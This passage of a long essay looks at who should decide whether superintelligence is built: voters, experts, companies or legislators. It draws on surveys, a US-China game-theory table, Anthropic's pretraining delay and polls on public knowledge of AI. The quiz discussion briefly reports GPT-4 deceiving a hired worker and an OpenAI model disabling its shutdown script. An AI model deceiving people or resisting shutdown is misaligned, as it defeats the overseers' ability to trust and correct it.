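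Representatives have their own weaknesses. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of the 2023 statement on extinction, and political institutions are slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei notes that models that could hardly program at all have taken over most of the coding at the leading companies in about four years, which is two terms of the US House of Representatives. Downs's problem also weakens representative government, because a voter who knows nothing about AI can't tell whether their representative has handled it well.

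Downs's argument is stronger against a referendum on the details of AI policy than against a vote on whether to build superintelligence at all. Whether to build it depends heavily on how much risk people are willing to take, and they don't need a technical education to know that.

### Mosques, chatbots and majorities

Even well-informed voters can treat a minority badly. Andy Masley's essay *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes an imaginary town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but many of their neighbours think Islam is a false religion that sends people to hell, so the mosque will probably lose the vote. Masley calls this "homogenizing" democracy, in which the majority uses its power to make everyone live by its values. He prefers "pluralist" democracy, which gives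 people control over their government without letting them override one another's way of life.

About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. Masley asks whether a product should be allowed to exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care. Most people would say yes about almost any other product. Masley thinks opponents of data centres avoid this conclusion by claiming that nobody wants AI, which leaves its users out of the debate.

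Masley makes a similar objection to letting the public choose the values of AI models. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, who led the slave-owning Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and the median American is unsure about evolution. This counts against setting a model's values by opinion poll, but less against Frazier's proposal for a randomly chosen council, whose members could change their minds after hearing from historians and biologists.

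Masley exempts catastrophe from this argument. People have a right to decide democratically whether their neighbours may own nuclear weapons, and Masley thinks they have a similar right over AI that threatens humanity's survival or concentrates power in a few hands. Superintelligence might kill the people who voted against it, whereas a mosque does its opponents no physical harm. Protecting minorities can therefore be a reason not to build superintelligence. In the world vote on a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a ban would deny the enthusiasts a technology they wanted, but a majority vote to build would risk the lives of the 40 per cent who refused.

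People who dislike something often persuade themselves that it is dangerous. Masley thinks this has happened with data centres, and that most of the alarming stories about them prove unfounded when checked. If a majority may forbid only what does real harm, somebody has to judge whether the harm is real, and experts seem the obvious people to ask.

### Experts and the risks they would accept

Specialists read the trials of a new heart drug and decide whether to license it. Nobody proposes holding a referendum instead, and patients are probably safer with specialists deciding. AI seems to need specialists even more than medicine does, because the evidence is technical, much of it is secret, and it changes from month to month.

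In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners about advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 per cent of them had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. Twenty-six per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

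The researchers also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. They compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk.

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of those who answered both questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45 per cent | 25 |
| In the same range | 16 per cent | 9 |
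| In a lower range | 39 per cent | 22 |

Adding the first two rows gives the survey's best-known result, that 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributed this view to "a majority of national security experts". But only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, and the 34 who make up the 61 per cent are less than a third of everyone surveyed. Fewer than half of the 56 clearly put the risk above their limit. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and the institute recruited people through its professional networks instead of sampling at random. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who already thought AI was important. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence,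 supported the project.

The survey still shows that serious concern about AI catastrophe extends beyond activists and AI companies. It also shows a problem with leaving the decision to experts, because those surveyed disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates for loss of control ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Thirty-five per cent of them set the limit for acceptable risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent, 12 per cent set it at 20 per cent or higher, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name one.

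More research could narrow the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. It can't settle how much risk is worth taking, because experts have no special knowledge of how much other people value their lives. Experts do set such limits in other fields. In 1986 America's nuclear regulator decided that a power station should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. But the regulator acted under laws passed by Congress and had asked the public for comments. AI experts could work the same way, estimating the risk and enforcing a limit that the public or its representatives had approved.

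Governments would also need experts who don't depend on the companies. In their written answers, respondents complained that officials have "no independent capacity for evaluation" and rely on what the industry tells them. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, highlighted their fear of regulatory capture, in which the companies come to steer the officials who should supervise them. Cautious experts don't necessarily set policy, either. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

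### Building without permission

Supporters of what the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation" think that neither voters nor regulators should have to approve a technology in advance. They would let inventors try things, customers reject what they don't like and courts punish those who cause harm. Nobody in 1990 could have listed the uses of the web, so a committee asked to approve it would have been guessing. Regulators also have a bias towards delay, because the public sees the victims of a dangerous drug they approve but can't identify the patients a delayed drug would have saved. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he also recognizes the harm delay can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

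American companies already need permission to sell a new drug, build a nuclear reactor or fly passengers in a new type of aircraft. Legislators usually imposed these requirements because punishing harm afterwards had not protected people well enough. An accident that caused human extinction would leave no court to punish the company and nobody to compensate. Even after a smaller disaster, a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. The argument against requiring permission is therefore strong for most uses of AI, including most chatbots, but weak for the catastrophes that advocates fear.

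The US government no longer treats the most capable models as ordinary products, and it made this change without a public vote. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

President Trump has become somewhat more willing to accept limits. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose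 any form of robust regulation".

### The race with China

Trump's condition about China is the most influential argument against slowing down. An American referendum would not bind China, so if American companies stopped, Chinese ones could overtake them, and an authoritarian government might then control the most powerful technology in the world. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk from 17 points in 2023 to about 3.

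Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the companies: each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. The idea also fits the two countries, though whether they are really in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the race is.

Suppose the United States and China can each race or slow down. The outcome is worth 60 to the United States if both slow down, 100 if it wins alone, 50 if both race and 20 if China wins alone. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that if either country races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. The table gives the average value to the United States.

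| Risk of catastrophe from racing | United States | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Slows | 60 | 18 |
| 10 per cent | Races | 90 | 45 |
| 50 per cent | Slows | 60 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | Races | 50 | 25 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, the United States should race whatever China does. If China's position is the same, both will race and each will get a payoff of 45, although they could have had 60. They need a treaty with inspections, because each would be tempted to cheat. When the risk is 50 per cent, the United States should race only if China does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A treaty is much easier to keep in this case, because neither country gains by breaking it while the other complies.

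With these numbers, the change happens at a risk of 40 per cent. If winning alone were worth only 70, the change would happen at about 14 per cent. So it is easier for both governments to stop together when they believe the race is more dangerous and expect to gain less by winning it. The United States does not gain in either case by slowing down while China races, so opponents of a one-sided pause are right on this point.

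Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts much of this but still recommends pausing first. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead could last. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. A lead of 6 to 12 months would allow a pause of some months, which might be enough to begin negotiations but probably not to finish them.

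There are some signs that an agreement is possible. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that a slowdown would need both countries to take part, and most American advocates of a slowdown agree. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development, but did not ask for a pause now.

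### Letting society adapt

OpenAI has long made another argument for continuing to build, that releasing AI in stages is safer than developing it in secret and unveiling it all at once. It argues that people can then learn what each model can do, schools and employers can adjust, and security teams can fix the weaknesses each model exposes before a stronger one arrives. The launch of Mythos gives this some support, since Anthropic's partners had about two months to look for flaws before ordinary users got a comparable model.

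The argument assumes that models arrive slowly enough for people to keep up. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused its training. He later said on a podcast, Axios reports, that developers might have to pace AI to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden". Gradual release also does little to prepare people for models that companies don't release. People used to Claude Fable 5.2, for example, have had no chance to adjust to the research model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

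### Anthropic slows itself down

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is an example of a company setting the pace alone. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

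This delay is the strongest recent evidence that a company can act responsibly without anyone forcing it to. Amodei called it "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The six weeks are between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead over China that he described. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so investors did not seem to mind. One day's trading doesn't prove much, but one would not expect such a rise if caution were commercially ruinous.

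The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to that promise and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days, but in this model a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. He had earlier written that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained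 a year or two.

Häggström had already compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, written after he read the new offer, Häggström (2026) thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Amodei anticipates such criticism and calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

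That promise leaves Anthropic to judge its own safety. Anthropic will also decide in January whether it has made enough progress to start training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to this arrangement. Karpf points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator working inside Anthropic, with the same skills as its staff but a fifth of their pay, will eventually apply for a job there. Such evaluators, in Karpf's view, would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books until Enron collapsed in 2001.

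Google's experience suggests that companies are also unreliable at involving the public. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, spent years trying to get outside oversight of its work. In an interview that Masley quotes, he recalls that Google appointed an ethics board of nine outsiders, including the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Campaigners objected to her remarks about gay and transgender people, several members left and the board fell apart within a week. Google then lost interest in a plan to make DeepMind more independent. An advisory board is less secure than a legislature because the company can drop it whenever it becomes a nuisance.

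Amodei himself does not want to rely on voluntary restraint. His essay proposes laws that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and would block the training of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Karpf suspects that Anthropic favours rules that suit it, and these rules may well do so, since the company already follows some of them. That is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves rather than do without them.

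Supporters of innovation sometimes want legislation too. Early in 2026, Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over the use of its models for targeting autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued that "ad hoc standoffs" could not settle such questions. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), Castro calls for open debate and clear legal limits. Many people who approved of Anthropic's refusal would have been less happy if another company had quietly agreed.

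### Whether superintelligence is the wrong subject

O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence makes AI companies more powerful. An executive warns that AI could end the world, then says it is coming anyway and only a responsible company can build it safely. The warning makes the company seem indispensable, helps justify enormous investment and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. Meanwhile, Amazon uses handheld devices to dictate warehouse workers' movements and monitor their toilet breaks. People in poor countries look at images of child abuse all day to train AI systems to filter out such images. O'Sullivan argues that governments could act on these harms now but spend too much of their effort on imaginary machines.

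In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a more philosophical case. It argues that much of the debate has three faults. People treat superintelligence as inevitable when it is a choice. They multiply guessed probabilities by vast numbers of future lives, which makes any present injustice look negligible. And they present this reasoning as neutral because everyone opposes extinction, although it favours one moral theory over others that put rights first. The focus on extinction also suits the companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't.

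AI companies can benefit from frightening people, just as makers of smoke alarms benefit from the fear of fire, but this doesn't make the danger imaginary. Most of the national security practitioners who worried about losing control of AI had no AI to sell, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere really happened. The criticism that people treat superintelligence as inevitable applies to many executives, but hardly to campaigners who want to ban it.

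Loi and colleagues are right that nobody can measure the probability of extinction by counting past cases, and the huge spread of answers in the survey of practitioners supports this. Their objection to counting future lives matters less, because the case for caution doesn't depend on counting them. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive would mean 83 million expected deaths.

Neither O'Sullivan nor Loi and colleagues want to leave AI to the companies. O'Sullivan would give citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition or predictive policing. Under O'Sullivan's proposals, workers would also help decide how software manages them, and the public or cooperatives would own some of the most important computing resources. Loi and colleagues want affected communities to help assess what AI does to people's rights. They take long-term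 risks seriously but object to making them the sole focus.

Some of this overlaps with what AI safety advocates want. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements should limit the most dangerous research, which is close to the Statement on Superintelligence. But a ban on superintelligence would not help the warehouse worker, and a city's ban on facial recognition would not slow work on a model inside Anthropic. Researchers have tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about other harms. Legislators can address both kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of facial recognition, regulates software that sorts job applicants, and sets separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

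## What people know about frontier AI

The public has clearly heard of AI, but advocates and their opponents tend to agree that it knows little about frontier AI. It is partly true that people know little about what AI systems can do. There is little evidence on whether they know what the companies are trying to build, and the most direct figure is two and a half years old.

### Hearing about AI and using it

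By February 2026, 96 per cent of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Half of these had heard "a lot", which is 48 per cent of all adults, up from 26 per cent in 2022. Nearly all the growth came before 2025, when the figure had already reached 47 per cent. (The centre dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

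The centre also asked what technology first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent thought of robots or science fiction. ChatGPT is already on sale, whereas advocates worry about what its maker will build next.

Pollsters report widely different figures for how many people use AI. In the Pew survey, 51 per cent of adults did not use chatbots. A month later, only 27 per cent told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they never used AI tools. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 81 per cent of Americans had used AI at some point, leaving 19 per cent who had not. The figures differ mainly because the pollsters counted different things. YouGov's examples of AI included voice assistants and recommendation systems, which many people use without thinking of them as AI. YouGov's survey also found that 18 per cent of Americans use AI every day, although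 a heading on its page wrongly gives the figure as more than four in five.

AI use is probably growing, though its exact level is uncertain. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of US adults had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, in the week before a survey in May. The figure was 52 per cent in early 2025.

People in poorer countries have heard much less about AI. In a 25-country survey by the same centre in spring 2025, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. India has more than twice as many people as those four rich countries combined. If superintelligence would endanger everyone, the typical person at risk has probably heard a good deal less about AI than the typical American.

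Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers far more countries. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited users of its Claude models to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears, and people in 159 countries did. A software engineer in South Korea said, "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." Some people far from California have clearly thought about superintelligence, but everyone interviewed was already using a frontier company's product, so the interviews can't show how many other people in their countries have thought about it.

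### Company names and technical terms

In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology worked with YouGov to ask 2,187 registered American voters which technology companies on a list they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026) reports that 96 per cent had heard of Google and Amazon, 74 per cent of OpenAI, 54 per cent of the chip maker Nvidia, 47 per cent of Anthropic, 42 per cent of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 15 per cent of Elon Musk's xAI.

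The list also included Moros, a company that doesn't exist. Only 1.8 per cent of voters claimed to have heard of it. This means few people were ticking boxes at random, and even for xAI, most of the 15 per cent who claimed to have heard of it probably had.

People can recognise a company's name without knowing what it does. Nearly everyone has heard of Google, but many must know it as a search engine and not as a frontier AI company. The figures for name recognition are therefore more useful as upper limits on this knowledge. In March, at least half of American voters could not have known that Anthropic had any particular fears about its models, because they had never heard of the company. Voters with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely to recognise its name than those who had gone no further than high school, and Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans. The share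 who recognise the name has probably risen since, after a year of frequent headlines.

Even fewer people know the technical vocabulary. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for, and 34 per cent got it right while 48 per cent were unsure. Among people who use AI daily, only 41 per cent knew. This matters very little, since many people who regularly send PDFs don't know what that abbreviation stands for either.

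In March 2026, 45 per cent of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, about the same as the 47 per cent who said so a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research something rose from 37 to 51 per cent. People may have learned little about AI from using it, or they may have learned something but also discovered how much more there was to know, and so rated themselves lower.

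### A quiz on what AI can do

Testing people on what they know about AI is more reliable than asking them to rate their own knowledge, provided the answer key is correct. In the autumn of 2025, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes a quiz on 16 abilities. For each one, people said whether AI already had it, would have it within some number of years, or never would, or that they weren't sure.

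The firm put 24 per cent of people in a high-knowledge group (12 or more correct answers), 61 per cent in a moderate one (8 to 11) and 15 per cent in a low one (7 or fewer). Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate languages, and many knew that it could not run a successful company. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and even fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down.

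People rated as having "moderate knowledge" may not know much. The natural way to mark a question about present abilities is to check whether the person thinks AI has the ability now. Someone who knew nothing and answered by coin toss would then get 8 out of 16 on average, which is a moderate score. The binomial distribution gives the share of coin-tossers who would land in each group.

| Group | Correct answers | Adults surveyed | Coin-tossers |
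|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 to 16 | 24 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Moderate | 8 to 11 | 61 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Low | 0 to 7 | 15 per cent | 40 per cent |

The public did clearly better than chance, with far more high scores and far fewer low scores than coin tosses would produce. But someone with a moderate score might know a fair amount or almost nothing. If Bryson Gillette had marked more strictly, for example by requiring the right number of years for abilities that AI did not yet have, guessing would have raised scores less and a moderate score would be better evidence of knowledge.

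Some of the "right" answers are also debatable. By 2025 there was good evidence that AI could deceive. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 had told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight so that the worker would help it with a puzzle designed to keep machines out of websites. There was also some evidence on shutdown, as the research group Palisade had reported that an OpenAI model sometimes disabled the script that was about to switch it off. But both situations were artificial, and critics of the shutdown test thought the model was simply trying to finish its task. A careful person who had read about both cases could have answered "not sure" and scored lower than someone who believed AI could do anything.

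On another item, people are scored as correct if they say that AI can't feel genuine emotions. Most researchers would probably agree, but philosophers still argue about it, and nobody has a test that would settle the question.

The correct answers to questions about AI also change with time. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) surveyed Americans for the polling firm Public First and found that many thought AI was good at mathematics and bad at sounding sympathetic. These people were picturing an ordinary computer, and the researchers pointed out that almost the reverse was true. By November 2026, a version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who still holds both beliefs is now right about mathematics, without having learned anything, but still wrong about sympathy.

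Which age group seems better informed about AI depends on the measure. In the YouGov survey, 60 per cent of Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s on) knew what "LLM" stands for, compared with 18 per cent of baby boomers. Young voters were also more likely to recognise OpenAI and DeepSeek. But older people did better on the 16-item quiz. People aged 55 or over made up 47 per cent of the high scorers but less than two-fifths of American adults, while the low scorers were disproportionately young. Young people may know more of the vocabulary while older people follow more news, or older people may be more sceptical, which helps on questions where the correct answer is that AI can't do something.

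Using AI often doesn't seem to teach people much about what it can do. High and moderate scorers used it about as often as adults in general. Low scorers did too, except that more of them, 29 per cent, had never tried it. High scorers also didn't rate their own knowledge much higher, with 35 per cent claiming a working knowledge of AI, compared with 31 per cent of moderate scorers and 24 per cent of low scorers.

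All these percentages are less precise than they look. Bryson Gillette gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which assumes a simple random sample and does not account for weighting. The firm recruited people partly by text message and partly through an online panel, and says it selected all of them at random. Most online panels consist of volunteers, and if this one did, the people selected from it were volunteers even if the firm chose them at random.

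### Surveys that supply the answer

After the quiz in the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette gave people a description of superhuman AI before asking them about it. They read that such systems would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that "Multiple companies, including Meta and OpenAI, have stated that they intend to build" them. They also read that many researchers expected a rapid transition once AI reached the level of human experts, possibly within months or weeks.

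Survey respondents first read the information that advocates say the public lacks, so their later answers don't show who already knew it. Of those surveyed, 67 per cent thought that somebody would develop superhuman AI, but some of them may have first come across the idea just before they answered.

It is sensible for an opinion survey to describe the technology first, because otherwise one person might answer about robots and another about a better search engine. But the survey then measures what people think once they have been introduced to the subject. The same is true of a later poll by the firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm questioned 1,000 registered voters in September 2026 and defined superintelligent AI for them as smarter than humans at nearly everything. A majority opposed building it, but that doesn't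 show that a majority had already heard of the plan.

Questions without a definition can mislead in a similar way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The question is itself a kind of warning, and people can start to worry about something when a pollster mentions it, so the result does not show that earlier warnings had reached three-quarters of the country.

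A pollster could test awareness better by starting the interview with an open question about what companies such as OpenAI are ultimately trying to build, and recording people's answers in their own words. Later the pollster could offer a list of possible aims that includes a false one, as the Caltech researchers did with Moros. If 60 per cent of people said that the companies were trying to build superintelligence, but 40 per cent also ticked an aim that no company has, guessing would account for much of the first figure.

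### What the companies are trying to build

When Dupont and colleagues asked in May 2024, 44 per cent of Americans said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence. This supports the advocates' complaint much better than any figure on how many people have heard of AI.

The true share of people who didn't know was probably higher than 44 per cent in 2024. People don't like to look ignorant, and it is easy to claim to have known something that a pollster has just mentioned. Some of the rest may have had only a vague impression that technology companies want to build very clever machines. But many people must really have known, so it was already an exaggeration to say that nobody had told the public.

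Since that survey, MIRI's leaders have published a book on the subject, the Future of Life Institute has issued its Statement on Superintelligence, and a US senator has proposed a ban. Far more people also use the companies' products. These changes have probably reduced the share who don't know, but any estimate of how much would be a guess. Campaigners who quote the 44 per cent as current are relying on an old survey.

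Later polling by Quinnipiac University offers indirect evidence of what people know. It asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. In April 2025, 54 per cent of Americans said they didn't know enough to say. By March 2026 this had fallen to 46 per cent, while the share who said that AI's leaders did not represent them had risen from 37 to 47 per cent. The share who felt represented stayed at 5 per cent. Someone could say that AI's leaders don't represent them because of a chief executive's politics or wealth, without any idea of what the company is building.

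Less is known about whether people have heard of the companies' fears. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never come across the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the companies' heads signed. Ordinary voters are probably no more aware of it, since following public affairs is a lawmaker's job. However, ControlAI has an interest in finding ignorance, and the lawmakers it met were not a random sample.

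People can also hear what the companies say and not believe it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, few respondents thought expert-level AI was likely to lead quickly to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many researchers expected it to. Those who doubted it knew of the prediction and disagreed with it, so it would be a mistake to count them as unaware.

### The expectations gap

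In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to the American public and to its own staff. The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could do already, but not about what it would be able to do in the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work.

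The agreement about the present counts against the idea that the public badly underestimates today's AI, but the comparison makes the public look slightly better informed than it is. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the researchers left out members of the public who answered "don't know", who made up 12 to 21 per cent depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent of all the members of the public asked.

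The public sample was large (10,980 people), but it came from an opt-in online panel run by the polling company Morning Consult, so it excluded adults who don't use the internet. A month later, in September, the company put the same questions to 7,613 people, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large change in samples of this size. The quick shift suggests that many people probably don't hold this belief firmly.

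The public is not complacent either. The researchers used an economic model to estimate how fast each person's answers implied the American economy would grow in 2030. The median was 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for American adults. The adults' figure is about twice the usual rate, so few ordinary Americans would have named one that high if asked directly.

Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. According to PyTorchKR, the researchers' interpretation is that the two groups seem to hold similar theories of how AI affects jobs but have had different experiences of what it can do. That is plausible, because 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff, who spend their days with some of the best models and know how to use them, said that AI cut a task to a quarter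 of the time or less, compared with 26 per cent of Americans who use AI at work. But someone who expects AI to transform science by 2030 is also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and someone who owns shares in the company has a reason to hope it will.

The staff may turn out to be right, but they are making a forecast, so people who don't share it aren't missing a fact. Other well-informed people expect slower progress. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100 and, supposing it happened, expected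 it in 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) said 2047. This is a much higher bar than a single great discovery, so the panel's forecasts don't flatly contradict those of Anthropic's staff. Still, some well-informed people agree with members of the public who expect the most dramatic changes to take decades.

The institute also asked members of the public some of its questions. One used a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Others were about the longest software task an AI model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

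| Median forecast, or mean for the scale | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's place on the scale by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI can do eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The public expected less from AI than the other groups did. Its view of AI's importance hardly changed over nine months of rapid progress, while superforecasters' views changed more than five times as much.

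Recent results support the people who expected fast progress. When the institute began asking, the longest task was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left.

The experts had also been too cautious about mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and the Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60 per cent chance comes to

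1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent a year. It happened roughly a year after the paper appeared. One early success doesn't prove a probability wrong, but together with METR's result it suggests that the outside experts' dates deserve less trust than their credentials would suggest. Murphy and colleagues had observed that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. In 2025 a reader could reasonably take that as a reason to discount the warnings, and it is a weaker reason now.

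Anthropic's staff may be wrong about the future of AI, but what they expect is a fact that the public can know. A person could have good grounds for thinking that AI won't make a Nobel-level discovery until the 2040s, but would be mistaken to assume that the people building AI agree, and one sentence in a newspaper could correct that mistake. The study asked Americans about AI's abilities, its spread through the economy and their own jobs. Asking what they thought the company's staff believed would have tested more directly whether the public has been kept uninformed.

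## What people want done about frontier AI

People don't need to know much about frontier AI to want something done about it. Polls of Americans from 2025 and 2026 consistently found, whoever paid for them, that most want companies to develop it more slowly and under safety rules enforced by someone outside those companies. Support for some kind of halt varies much more, from 21 to 82 per cent, depending mostly on what would be halted and what other options the poll offered.

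### Going slower

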